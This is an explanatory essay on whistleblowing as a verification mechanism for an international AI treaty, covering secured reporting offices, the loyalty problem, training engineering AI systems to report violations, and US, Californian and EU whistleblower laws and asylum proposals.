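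Tools for anonymous communication, such as Tor, do not protect someone whose computer is compromised or whose room has a camera. Baker and colleagues therefore go further in meeting the objections, proposing that the Prover regularly send relevant staff to an office that the Verifier has secured, perhaps near their workplace. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that the length of a visit would not identify a whistleblower.

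An employee might have evidence of a violation without realizing it. Baker and colleagues would let employees read the parts of the Prover's declarations that concern their work and say whether those parts are true. The employee would use a computer in a room with a representative from each side, neither of whom could see the screen. The Verifier would take away only a cryptographic commitment, to confirm that the employee read the same declaration the Prover made elsewhere.

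The Prover might send impostors or leave out the people who know most. The Verifier could look for missing researchers in publications and on social media, and check whether visitors have the knowledge their jobs require. The impostors could also report the deception. But covering every relevant company would be hard. TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so only some employees could make the visits.

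These measures would make it harder to block whistleblowers or hide them from the Verifier, but they do not solve the problem of loyalty. Baker and colleagues concede that a state might divide up the work and choose its people so well that every accomplice would lie, even if offered rewards or asylum. They agree with Harack and colleagues on this point.

Still, a program that the state can defeat may be worth having if defeating it makes a forbidden project much harder to carry out. A state that lets only five people know about the project must either staff it with those five or deceive everyone else who works on it. This becomes easier as AI takes over more of the work. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that automation could leave fewer human witnesses, and AI now writes most of the leading labs' code. They suggest that states could require AI systems that do engineering work to be trained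 to report violations. Someone could remove that training, but that person would be another potential whistleblower.

### What the law protects

Recent laws and bills mostly deal with reporting inside a country. California's SB 53 protects AI employees who report a safety risk, but only if the risk could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the group of people the law covers. The European Union's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the act.

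US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and included contractors. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, reported on September 18 that the Senate had failed to bring its version of the bill to the floor, so the amendment had not come to a vote there.

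Even that broader standard may not suit a treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a similar standard already protects US government contractors, but a "substantial and specific danger" may be difficult to prove when experts disagree about the risks of AI. An engineer might know that a training run exceeds a treaty limit but be unable to show that the run is dangerous. Lawmakers could fix this by protecting reports of treaty violations without requiring proof of danger.

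Domestic whistleblower protection helps when a company is hiding a violation from its own government. An engineer can tell the national regulator, which can act or inform the other side. The protection helps much less if the government ordered the violation, because the engineer would be reporting it to the government responsible. Telling a foreign Verifier instead could be a crime, since many states punish the unauthorized sharing of state secrets.

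A treaty would therefore have to require each state to legalize certain reports to the Verifier. Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides agree on what a protected report may contain. It could describe the violation and give enough information to investigate it, but could include copies of models, data or code only if privacy-preserving technology protected them.

A government that is already breaking the treaty might break this promise too, so whistleblowers may also need asylum in another country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes asylum for whistleblowers and their families. According to its commentary, states may need a further agreement to ensure that reporting AI violations counts as a legal ground for claiming persecution. Asylum would also be of little use to whistleblowers whose government will not let them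 leave.
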